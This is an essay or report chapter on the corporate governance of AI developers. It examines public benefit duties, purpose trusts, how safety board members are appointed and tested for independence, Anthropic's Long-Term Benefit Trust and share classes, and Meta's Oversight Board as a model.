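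Stockholders also seem unlikely to sue on the public's behalf very often. Some surely care about hospitals, but Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales expect conscience to have little effect in a company with many small stockholders. (*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, discusses their work at length.) People act on their scruples to the extent that they feel responsible for the result, and someone with a few shares knows her vote will not decide anything. She may dislike a bidder who plans to make the company more profitable and more harmful, but still sell him her shares at a good price.

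Companies could strengthen the duty without new legislation. The Delaware Code requires a report on the public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders. A charter or bylaws can require the company to publish the report or to have an outside body certify its progress. A charter can also provide that a failure to balance competing interests counts as disloyalty, but a board would be unlikely to volunteer for this because it would expose directors to damages.

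### A trust with no beneficiaries

Another way to bring in the public is to give power over the company to a trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named people, such as the founder's grandchildren, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has a goal instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust with the same purpose as the company. Its trustees speak for the public, but no member of the public can sue them as a beneficiary.

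Somebody else must therefore have the right to enforce the trust. The founder can name an enforcer, and if the founder doesn't, a court will. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, but its legal advisers have written that the company can sue, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this curious. Stockholders may well sue trustees who damage the company, but they are unlikely to sue trustees who allow an unsafe but profitable release. In the example above, winning such a suit would mean losing their share of a gain of 80.

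The trustees may still be diligent, and having no financial stake in the release already makes them better placed than the mediator. But if they are lax, the people entitled to complain will have the least reason to. A better enforcer would have access to the trustees' records and nothing to gain from the company's sales. Nonprofits have something closer to this, because a state attorney general can usually sue their directors. A purpose trust could name a public official or an independent organisation to do the same, although that enforcer would be another unelected guardian of the public whom somebody has to check.

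### Seats for the public

McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest letting the government appoint one or a few directors, or observers who attend meetings but cannot vote. They compare this to a proposal to give banking regulators a special share in the largest banks. The appointed directors would speak for the public because an elected government chose them, and voters could correct a bad choice by changing the government.

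An elected government has a more convincing mandate than any trustee, but elections are a slow and imprecise way to supervise one director at one company. A government also represents only its own citizens, while the hospitals at risk may be in any country. It may even want the model released sooner, for military use. McDonnell and Rozenshtein themselves warn that governments could become the most dangerous actors of all if they enter an AI arms race.

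They do not want the government to appoint a majority. A single public director on a board of seven could not stop the release in the example, but she could learn that the expected loss was 300, which the public might otherwise never find out, and make her colleagues discuss it. Under ordinary company law, however, she would owe her duties to the company, like any other director, and could not simply pass its secrets to a regulator. A law that created such seats would therefore have to say what public directors may disclose and to whom.

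A citizens' panel would involve members of the public directly. The organisers draw its members by lot, much as courts choose jurors, and the members hear from experts before giving a joint opinion. The company cannot pick people it likes, and the members have no permanent position to protect. But whoever runs the panel can steer its answer by choosing the question and the experts. The panel disbands afterwards, so the only way to correct a bad decision is to ask another panel.

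Delaware's statute leaves open how much weight directors should give to harm outside the company. A panel could settle that question, though it would be too slow to decide whether to release a model on Monday. If the panel decided that a dollar lost by an outsider should count the same as a dollar earned by the team, a safety board could apply that rule to each release. The experts would still have to estimate the 300, and they might honestly put it anywhere from 30 to 3,000.

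Employees and users are easier to identify than "the public", and there are precedents for giving them seats. McDonnell and Rozenshtein mention cooperatives, whose workers choose the directors, and credit unions, whose customers do. Staff on the board would know a great deal about a model's faults, and their colleagues could vote them out if they ignored those faults. But employees are part of the firm, and those paid partly in shares gain from a profitable release, so staff members would not be neutral about what the board should do with their information.

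User representatives have a different weakness, which is that the people a model harms may not be its users. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital, for example, the hospital may not be a user. Depositors at a credit union, by contrast, lose their own money if it is badly run, so their interests largely coincide with its safety. Most users of a model mean no harm, but if a release were delayed, they too would mainly notice that they didn't have the product. Elections among users would correct directors who served users badly, but not necessarily directors who failed everyone else.

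McDonnell and Rozenshtein also raise the possibility of letting AI safety organisations appoint directors. These organisations would probably understand the risks better than a panel or most officials. They have a weaker claim to speak for the public, because the public did not choose them and they answer to their own boards and donors. They may not represent patients who would benefit from a faster release, for example. It seems better to give such an organisation one seat among several than a veto.

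### Duties without incentives

All these arrangements depend on people doing their jobs. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, doubt that company leaders will. They examined leaders' incentives and whether leaders had protected stakeholders in the past when they were free to do so. They concluded that encouraging leaders to serve stakeholders is inadequate and substantially counterproductive, and that people who care about stakeholders should reject this approach.

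The objection is that if stockholders elect the directors and the directors are paid in shares, telling them to think about hospitals as well does not change what they gain or lose from a decision. It mostly gives them a respectable explanation for whatever they decide. Blair and Stout recount Milton Friedman's related worry that executives and directors whom the public did not elect would spend a company's resources on their own idea of social responsibility.

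Bebchuk and Tallarita were writing about companies in general, but their objection fits AI developers well. McDonnell and Rozenshtein share it about ordinary public benefit corporations. They argue that statements of purpose, legal duties and reports will do little to stop a company that uses the public as a pretext for pursuing profit. When they wrote, OpenAI was reportedly planning to give up nonprofit control and become such a corporation, and they called that status a "fig leaf". OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left the nonprofit with power over the directors, which they thought was the part that mattered.

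They reply that appointment can change directors' incentives where a duty cannot. If a foundation or trust chooses the directors, a director who rejects a profitable release need not fear that stockholders will vote her out, but she may lose her seat for approving something reckless. This also changes who takes the job, since people who mainly want to raise the share price have little reason to seek the approval of trustees whose purpose is safety.

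Foundations that own businesses are common in Denmark, and they provide some evidence that boards can be free of stockholders without ruining their companies. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that companies of this kind generally perform about as well financially as ordinary ones, often with less risk and more stability. The evidence on their treatment of society is thinner, but suggests that they do at least as well. These findings are encouraging, but Danish foundations have usually not had to decide whether to release something that might cause a catastrophe. Freedom from stockholders also does not make a board answer to the public, and many foundation boards choose their own successors.

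Pay can also change incentives. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it does not, and issuing bonds that the company has to repay only if it misses its social goals. In the paper's example, having to repay 100 after an unsafe release turns the team's gain of 80 into a loss of 20. But somebody trustworthy would have to judge whether the company had met its goals, and few investors are likely to lend on such terms. Share awards that pay out after three years would also do little about harms that take ten years to appear.

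How one company appoints and pays its safety board does not constrain its rivals. If the board stops a model and a competitor releases a similar one a month later, the board has protected the hospitals for only a month. McDonnell and Rozenshtein therefore propose that the government favor companies with stronger governance, through lighter regulation or preference in public contracts. At the extreme, the government would allow only those companies to develop AI. They also warn that impressive governance structures may make regulators complacent.

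*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* raises the same concern. It concludes that stakeholders need legislation and regulation to protect them, and that company leaders' promises can obscure that need. A law can require every developer to pay for the harm it causes, or to carry enough insurance to do so, whereas a single board cannot impose this on its company's competitors. This is compatible with a role for safety boards, because a well-chosen board can act on test results that legislators will not see until after the release.

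## Who appoints the members

Whoever chooses a safety board's members influences its decisions before it reviews any model. The appointer can pick people who have always thought that AI developers worry too much, without asking how they would vote.

### Five possible appointers

A chief executive often knows more of the candidates than anyone else and can tell which of them understand the technology. But the board is supposed to check the chief executive, and even an honest one will tend to find people who agree with him more sensible than people who don't. He may also choose members for publicity. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that celebrities add glamour to a board, which the company can use in its public relations.

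The board of directors usually appoints the members of a board committee. Its bias depends on who elected it. Directors elected by investors have a reason to avoid candidates who might delay a profitable product. If the chief executive and his co-founders hold several seats, letting the board choose may be little different from letting him choose.

Stockholders are likely to favor members who will approve a profitable release. The board in effect chooses for them when ownership is scattered, and the founders choose when they hold most of the votes.

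On a self-perpetuating board, sitting members choose their own successors. They know what the work involves and do not have to please anyone in the company. But they tend to choose people like themselves, and no outsider can correct a bad choice.

Lastly, an outside body such as a university, a professional society or a government could appoint the members. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's company board in this way. An outside body can ignore the company's sales targets, but it has interests of its own. A university that receives research money from a developer may not want to offend it, and a professional society may use the appointment to reward a distinguished member. Somebody also has to choose the outside body, and the arrangement offers little protection if the company can replace that body after an inconvenient appointment.

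The person who draws up the shortlist can matter more than the person who makes the appointment. Suppose ten people are qualified for a seat and three of them would be willing to block a release. A chief executive who picks a shortlist of five can leave out all three, so the appointer cannot choose any of them. If he can reject only one candidate, at least two of the three remain available. If the appointer only has to ask his opinion, all three remain available, although an appointer who wants to stay on good terms with him may treat a lukewarm opinion as a rejection.

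### First and later appointments

A new board has no sitting members, so somebody else has to choose the first ones. Schuett and colleagues describe two ways to choose them. The company's directors can appoint them, as Axon's did for its ethics board, or the company can set up a formation committee, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, which rules on content decisions at Facebook and Instagram. Schuett and colleagues lean towards a formation committee because the job takes time and expertise that directors may lack.

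A company that uses a formation committee still has some influence over who is appointed, because it picks the committee. But the committee can include outsiders, and it can disband once it has chosen the members, so it can't later threaten to replace those whose decisions it dislikes. A board of directors that appoints a safety board could still make that threat, because it remains in place after the safety board starts making decisions.

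For later appointments, Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members. Otherwise the company could change the board's direction one vacancy at a time. Directors and the public can still suggest candidates, so the sitting members can keep the decision without considering only their friends.

When a board's members choose their successors, the first appointments matter more, because the first members will choose the second group. The company can also truthfully say it no longer appoints anyone, while people it picked are still making the appointments.

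### Google's external council

Google's attempt to set up an outside board in 2019 failed because of its first appointments. On 26 March it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Google appointed the members itself, and little is public about how it found them.

Two of the eight members were controversial. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and many employees objected to her statements about transgender people and immigration. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and her appointment revived an argument from the year before, when staff had protested against Project Maven, Google's work for the US Department of Defense.

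More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher whom Google had also appointed, resigned on Twitter in protest at how the company had set up the council. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

Schuett and colleagues conclude that a mistake in the first appointments can threaten a board's survival. That seems right, but a formation committee might not have saved Google's council. Google may have wanted a conservative member, since a council that appealed only to the company's staff would have had less credibility with many politicians. A formation committee might have chosen James for the same reason, but it could have heard the objections before Google announced the names.

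Employees had no formal say in the appointments, but Google depends on their work and could not easily ignore them. In the terms of team production theory, one group of team members had an informal veto over the mediator. The employees used it because of who was on the council. The council had not yet given an opinion on any product, so the episode is poor evidence about whether its advice would have been useful.

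Google had reportedly agreed to create an earlier ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but it never published a list of members. Because the membership was secret, the board faced no petition, but nobody outside the company could find out whether the members were independent experts or Google executives. DeepMind's later Institutional Review Committee, which oversees its human rights policy, is a different body. Schuett and colleagues class it as an internal committee, made up of employees who usually have other jobs at the company.

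### Technical knowledge and ties to the industry

Gibbens's drone business tied her to an industry that might have used Google's technology, but it presumably also taught her something about how such technology works in practice. Appointers face this trade-off with almost every technical candidate. People who understand the most advanced models have usually learned about them at an AI developer, or from research that developers paid for or gave access to. They may own shares, have friends on the staff, or hope to work there again.

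Members without that background have fewer reasons to be lenient with the company, but they may not understand what they read. In the hospital example, a lay member would have to ask whether a criminal could have broken into the networks without the model, and whether the safeguards would stop most attempts. If only the company's staff can answer, she depends on the organisation she is meant to check.

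Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. They also think senior people can more easily get information and influence decisions, especially on a board that can only advise. But few people have the right expertise, and those who do generally have other commitments. None of the external boards they looked at seemed to require full-time work.

Mixing the two kinds of member helps up to a point. On a board of five, three members can outvote two technical members who have ties to the industry, but they may defer to those two on any question that sounds technical, which at a safety board is most of them. It would help to have at least one technical member whose career no longer depends on the company, or an outside adviser whom the board chooses. Microsoft's internal ethics committee invites engineers to its working groups when it needs them, but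 a company's own engineers would be a weak substitute for an outside adviser.

Few people are suitable, as Paul Christiano's career shows. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, became one of Anthropic's first trustees, left for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A rule against any past tie to a developer would have excluded him from both companies' safety boards, and would exclude many of the other people who can understand a safety test without help.

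### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose their successors, has real power over Anthropic. It grew out of a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into its investment documents in 2021. According to Anthropic's announcement of the Trust, the committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to improve the legal design and look for members.

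Anthropic's board of directors chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical essay from 2024, quotes an account in which the company's executives picked them. Both versions may be true, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, were also directors. Either way, people the trustees were supposed to check had a large part in choosing them. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar, called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

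The trustees choose all later members themselves. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, compare this to the way the directors of a nonprofit hospital appoint their successors. The three lawyers, who advised Anthropic on the design, add that trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. On paper, this does not give the company a veto. Trustees serve one-year terms, so that their colleagues often have to reconsider whether they should stay.

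The table lists the trustees whom Anthropic has announced.

| Trustee | Background when appointed | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
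| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment and former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Chris Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | |

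Stubbs joined the trust about a month before Anthropic's shares began trading. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the appointment came as the upcoming listing was putting more pressure on the company's unusual structure.

On these dates, the Trust had fewer than its intended five members from December 2023 until October 2026, and twice had only three. Anthropic's 2023 announcement gives no deadline for filling a vacancy. When the Trust is small, each remaining trustee has more influence over who becomes the next trustee or director. The delay may have had a good reason, since well-qualified people with no stake in the industry are hard to find. But a company that wanted a weaker trust would also have had little reason to object to the vacancies.

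The trustees' backgrounds have changed as well. Christiano had spent his career on AI safety, and three of the other four founding trustees ran charities. The newer trustees come from national security, law, economics and physics. None is known mainly for research on AI safety, though some know a good deal about AI policy. Cuéllar, for instance, co-led a California working group on the most advanced models, according to Anthropic (2026).

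Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic could reply that the trustees' main job is to choose directors, which requires good judgement of people. That is a fair defence of appointing a former central banker, whose old job also involved saying no to powerful people. But Anthropic also expects the trustees to advise it on a model's risks, and the defence is weaker for that work.

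### The Trust's seats and the founders' seats

The Trust's special Class T share at first gave it one of five board seats. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* relays a schedule that would give it two by July 2024 and three by November 2024. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. If the schedule held, the Trust could have elected a majority almost a year and a half earlier.

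The Trust has now chosen four of the seven directors: Narasimhan, Chris Liddell, Jay Kreps (co-founder of the software company Confluent) and Reed Hastings (co-founder of Netflix). All four have held senior jobs in large organisations, and none is known for work on AI safety. Apparently the Trust had only three trustees when it appointed Narasimhan and gained its majority. The other directors are Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, an investor.

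Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 divides the company's common stock into five classes. The table shows how they affect the election of directors.

| Class | Holder | Trust's four seats | Other three seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes | No vote |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | No vote | 50.1 percent of the vote |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | No vote | One vote per share, within the other 49.9 percent |
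| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No vote | No vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No vote | No general vote; votes on certain limited matters |

The Class F share has no claim on the company's profits. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four of the seven can choose who fills the other three seats even if every other stockholder disagrees. Financial Express reports that each continuing founder has one vote. If four founders left, any two of the remaining three could therefore control 50.1 percent of the general vote.

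The founders lose this power if fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Five founders would have to leave to trigger the change, which would then take about 18 months. KSL reports that the directors would afterwards serve staggered three-year terms, which would make it slower for anyone, perhaps including the trustees, to replace a whole board through ordinary elections.

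Unlike the trustees, the founders have a great deal of money at stake. Financial Express lists more than 240 million ordinary shares for each of them as of 30 September, a count that includes some stock options and share awards. According to The Straits Times, they have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. The pledge reduces their personal gain from a risky release, but the remaining 20 percent is still a fortune, and wanting to give away billions is also a reason to want a high share price.

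The founders can also have some influence over the Trust's four directors. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so its nominating committee, which looks for board candidates, does not have to be fully independent. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The company's audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express.

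The nominating committee cannot take away the Trust's four seats. But at many listed companies this committee also recommends which directors sit on the other committees. If Anthropic's does the same, the company's president has a say in who joins the safety and risk committee, which oversees decisions she helps to make. The Trust appointed both of the members KSL names for that committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, which is reassuring, though the full board could choose different directors next year.

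These committee memberships come from the October filing, which predates the listing on 19 November. The trustees' appointments and the Trust's majority on the board are older still. Anthropic was still revising its share documents two days before trading began, when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders' share is the newest part of the arrangement, because the company planned to issue it immediately before the offering closed. The Trust has therefore had almost no time to operate alongside public investors and founders with a guaranteed majority of the general vote.

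### Does choosing one's successors protect a mission?

Anthropic's way of appointing trustees arguably protects their independence. Investors can't vote for a trustee, however much of the company they buy, and a chief executive can't fill a vacancy with a friend unless the trustees agree. Only Shah remains of the five trustees Anthropic originally chose. Bernanke and Cuéllar had long careers before they joined and would probably lose little if they fell out with the company.

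A group is also less likely than one person to lose its purpose by accident. Suppose a founder fills a trust with five people who would all hold back a dangerous model whatever the consequences. They leave one at a time, and the remaining members choose each successor. They misjudge one successor in ten, who turns out to be unwilling to hold back any model.

Once all five seats have changed hands, the chance that most members are unwilling is slightly less than 1 percent. If one guardian chose one successor, the chance of an unwilling successor would be 10 percent at the first handover.

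This result assumes that the mistakes are independent and that the willing members still decide every appointment. If the trustees all rely on the chief executive's opinion of the candidates, they may make the same mistake each time. If half of the newcomers were unwilling, the chance of an unwilling majority would be 50 percent. A trust that starts divided is also less stable. If one member leaves from a willing majority of three to two, the remaining four are tied over her successor.

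Trustees who choose their own successors tend to preserve the first members' beliefs, whether or not those beliefs serve the mission. Five trustees who would never hold back a release, for example, would probably choose successors much like themselves. Self-selection therefore protects the mission only if the founders chose the first trustees well.

Anthropic's trustee appointments can be traced back to the company. When Fontaine joined, the other trustees were Shah, Bahl and Robinson, all chosen by Anthropic's board. These four were in office before Cuéllar's appointment, and Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar were in office before Bernanke's. Shah has been a trustee throughout. Everyone who had a vote was chosen either by the board or through a series of appointments that began with the board's choices, though this does not suggest that Shah or the others favor the company.

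The consultation rule makes appointments more circular. Trustees elect most of the directors, and they must consult the directors before choosing new trustees. A director elected by the trustees can therefore influence who will later decide whether she keeps her seat. Consultation has a legitimate purpose, since the company may know about a candidate's conflict of interest that the trustees have missed. Still, Anthropic says its trustees are selected "in consultation with Anthropic", and outsiders cannot tell how often that has changed who was selected.

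The appointments so far don't show whether the trustees choose independently. Anthropic's president publicly welcomed Cuéllar and Bernanke, as one would expect whether the trustees were choosing freely and well or avoiding anyone she might dislike. An appointment made over the chief executive's objection would be stronger evidence of independence, but there is no public record of one.

On balance, self-selection seems better than letting executives or investors choose, especially once a company has a lot to gain from a weak board. Its main defect is that it has no way to correct a poor choice of first trustees. One remedy would be to have an outside appointer, whom neither the company nor the trustees can replace, fill one or two of the five seats. The other trustees would keep their majority, but at least one colleague would not owe her seat to them or to the founders. The same appointer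 could fill any seat left empty for more than six months, so that neither the trustees nor the company could gain from keeping it vacant.

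## What independence means and how to test it

Appointment is only one way a safety board can depend on the people it checks. A member whom nobody at the company chose may still own its shares, rely on its staff for facts, or be an old friend of the founder.

Whether a member is independent also depends on whom she should be independent of and which decision she is making. In the hospital example, the committee member who owns a large block of shares may be quite independent of the chief executive when the board sets his salary, because stockholders gain if the company pays him less. She is much less independent when she votes on the release. A member who owned shares in the rival would have the opposite bias, since a delay would help her.

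A decision-maker is independent of someone in a particular decision if she owes him no loyalty that would sway her, he cannot make her better or worse off for deciding against him, and he does not control what she knows. In practice, there are five things to check.

| Kind of independence | What to ask about a member |
|---|---|
| Income | Would her pay or wealth change with the decision? |
| Appointment | Did the people she checks choose her, and do they decide whether she stays? |
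| Budget and staff | Can those people cut the board's money or reassign its employees? |
| Information | Can she learn about a model from anyone they do not control? |
| Personal ties | Would a no vote cost her a friendship, or hurt someone who helped her career? |

Suppose Dana, a retired judge, joins a safety board. A university appointed her for a fixed term, she receives a flat fee and she owns no shares. She has also been the founder's closest friend for thirty years. Dana would pass a test of independence based on income and appointment, but she would find it painful to tell him that his model is too dangerous to release.

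Erik, a safety researcher, earns his whole salary from the developer. He owns no shares, his contract runs for five years, and nobody can cut his pay or dismiss him over a decision. He probably has less to lose than Dana by voting no, although he looks less independent because he is an employee. That changes in the fifth year if the chief executive decides whether to renew his contract.

Suppose Farah sits on a developer's safety board and has no ties to the company, but the board has no staff and everything she knows about the model comes from slides that the executives approved. Without other information, she may vote in good faith for a dangerous release, the same mistake a biased member could make.

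Small links to the company can matter more than they seem to. If a member earns $200,000 a year in fees and owns $10 million of the company's shares, a delay that lowers the share price by 3 percent costs her $300,000, more than a year's fees. Overlapping seats also create a conflict, because a director of the OpenAI Foundation who sits on the company's board has to check decisions she helped to make.

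### Stock exchanges and courts

American stock exchanges test independence mostly by looking for jobs, payments and family links. On Nasdaq, a director is not independent if she has worked for the company in the past three years. She also fails if she or a close relative received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of those three years, excluding board fees and a few other payments. The New York Stock Exchange has similar limits. Both exchanges also expect a director's colleagues on the board to make the harder judgement of whether any other relationship compromises her.

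Erik fails these tests because he is an employee. Dana passes unless the board decides that her friendship with the founder would interfere with her judgement. The large stockholder can pass too. The New York exchange says its concern is independence from management, so even a large shareholding does not disqualify someone by itself.

The limits on business dealings are also loose for a big company. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director who runs another firm loses her independent status if payments between the two companies exceed 5 percent of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. At a developer with revenue of $40 billion, the head of a customer that spent $1.9 billion a year on its models would stay under the limit, even though she might badly want the next release.

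Delaware's courts judge directors' independence by looking at the particular decision and the people involved. In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), stockholders claimed that Larry Ellison, the software company's chief executive, and three other directors had sold shares knowing that results would disappoint. Oracle asked two new directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the company should pursue the claim. After a long investigation, they wrote a report of more than a thousand pages and recommended dropping the case.

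The professors had no financial stake in the outcome, and both had tenure. But one of the accused directors was a fellow Stanford professor who had taught one of them. Another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison's foundation had given it millions of dollars. The judge, Leo Strine, held that the professors had failed to prove their independence, because people have reasons other than money for not wanting to accuse a colleague or a benefactor of fraud. He did not accuse the professors of bad faith. The case went ahead, and the accused directors won it on the facts the next year.

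In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a stockholder wanted to sue Martha Stewart on behalf of her media company, and argued that its directors were too friendly with her to decide impartially whether the company should sue. One director was a longstanding friend who moved in the same social circles. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough, and that the stockholder needed facts suggesting that a director would rather risk her own reputation than the friendship.

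The cases differ partly in who had the burden of proof. Oracle's committee had to show that it was independent, while the stockholder in *Beam* had to cast doubt on the directors' independence, which the court presumed. A court might therefore find that the same friendship compromised Dana's independence under the first rule but not the second.

Delaware has since moved closer to the exchanges. Under a 2025 amendment to its company law, courts presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in a transaction if she isn't a party to it and the board has found that she meets the exchange's independence tests. A stockholder needs substantial and specific facts to rebut this presumption. A director's nomination or election by an interested person is not, by itself, evidence that she is interested too.

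That may be sensible for mergers, where companies need to know in advance whether a deal is safe from lawsuits. It is a poor standard for a safety board, because members could meet it even if the chief executive picked them and they owned millions in shares. A company could instead write the *Oracle* approach into the board's charter and require evidence that candidates are independent of executives, investors and large customers before they join.

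### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It has no say over the release of AI models, but Meta went further than most technology companies to separate the board from the company. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions.

The Oversight Board's separation from Meta starts with its funding. Meta gave a trust $130 million in 2019 and later promised $150 million more. When the Board announced the second sum, it explained that Meta cannot take back what it contributes. According to the Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), the trust works through its own company, which pays the members and employs the staff. A Meta executive who dislikes a ruling therefore cannot stop a member's pay or reassign the researchers who helped that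 member.

Meta picked the Oversight Board's first co-chairs and then selected the other original members jointly with them, according to the board's charter (2023). Today a committee of members looks for candidates and the whole board votes on them. Members serve three-year terms, for at most nine years in total, and the bylaws forbid removing them over content decisions.

Meta keeps some indirect influence because it selects the trustees, who can reject the board's candidates. The trustees have no role in deciding cases, but their outside interests still deserve attention. When the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* listed them in 2025, the trust's chair also sat on the board of Nvidia, a major supplier of chips to Meta. That probably has little effect on a ruling about a Facebook post, but it would matter a great deal if the same person approved members of a board that could delay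 an AI model.

The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless following one would break the law, and Meta has seven days to carry them out. Meta decides whether it has the capacity to apply a ruling to identical posts. The board's recommendations on broader policy are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

The board's access to information is weaker still. Meta must supply basic facts about each case, but it can refuse further requests on legal, privacy or safety grounds, or if it decides the board does not reasonably need the material. In September 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) was still waiting for the first report it had requested on how Meta would choose countries for community notes, a system in which users add context to posts. A month later, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still had no public metrics of how well it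 enforced its rules during elections. The board had asked for these metrics after Brazil's 2022 election.

*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) criticises the board but concludes that it achieved meaningful independence from Meta and brought about real reforms. But independence did not give the board a say in Meta's biggest change of policy. In January 2025, without consulting the board, Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and looser rules on some kinds of speech. A coalition of campaign groups urged all the board's members to resign (Engadget, *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*), but the board chose to stay and review the changes case by case.

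In spring 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases to the board. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing a compromise. One option was a full split, in which the board would work for other platforms and raise its own money.

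In late May, Meta agreed to add $13 million to keep its Oversight Board running through 2028. That is less than half of the $30 million a year it promised in 2024, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, though it comes on top of any money left in the trust. Meanwhile, the board's work was expanding to include its first review of how Meta disables whole accounts, which Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes.

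Nothing in these reports suggests that Meta cut the money to punish a ruling. Platformer's sources mention shifting priorities and the cost of building AI infrastructure. But a board can lose staff for reasons unrelated to its decisions, and its members can't know whether a harsh ruling would make the next funding negotiation harder. An irrevocable grant protects them only until the money runs out. If a board spends $30 million a year and has $60 million left, it has to persuade its funder to give more within two years.

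An endowment would avoid this. A board that spends $30 million a year would need a fund of $750 million, if the fund earns 4 percent after inflation. That is more than two and a half times the $280 million Meta had promised by 2022, but a company that spends tens of billions on data centres could afford it.

### A proposal from two of its members

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos sit on the Oversight Board and think that AI developers should copy much of its design. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call for independent bodies that decide specific questions and publish their reasons. As a minimum, they want:

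- irrevocable funding;
- members from around the world, with fixed, staggered terms, whom the company can remove only for cause;
- a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and a duty to act;
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

They also want the body to control its own membership and to apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law as such a standard. They praise Anthropic's trust as innovative, but criticise its unpublished agreement, its one-year terms and the stockholders' powers to override it.

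Both writers disclose their membership of the board, but they still have an interest in its model. They helped to build its reputation, and AI developers that adopted the design might become the board's clients. The two wrote in July 2026, a few months after reports that the board might have to find other companies to fund it. When the new money arrived in May, Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, said in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the board would share its lessons with AI developers.

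Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about three quarters of the recommendations at least in part. That is a respectable share, but a company could accept the easy recommendations and reject the difficult ones, and a simple count would not show it.

The main reason to be careful about copying the design is cost. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, so it can easily promise to obey. Holding back a model for three weeks might cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, which would give it a much stronger motive to contest the ruling or weaken its board afterwards. Another reason is speed. Meta's board aims to decide a standard case within 90 days of announcing it, and an urgent one within 30. A board that slow could set the conditions for releases in advance, but it would be too slow to help the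 hospitals on Monday.

The proposal's irrevocable funding and secure terms for members are no harder to arrange for an AI safety board than for other boards. Publishing the board's reasons is harder, because a full explanation of why a model is dangerous might help someone misuse it. The board could publish its conclusion at once and hold back the technical details.

### Do independent boards reduce risk?

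Research on ordinary companies gives little reason to expect independent directors to improve results by themselves. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Bhagat and Black (2002) studied more than 900 large American companies over about a decade. They subtracted the proportion of insiders on each board from the proportion of independent directors, and compared the result with measures of profit, growth and share returns. Companies with more independent boards did no better. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this helped.

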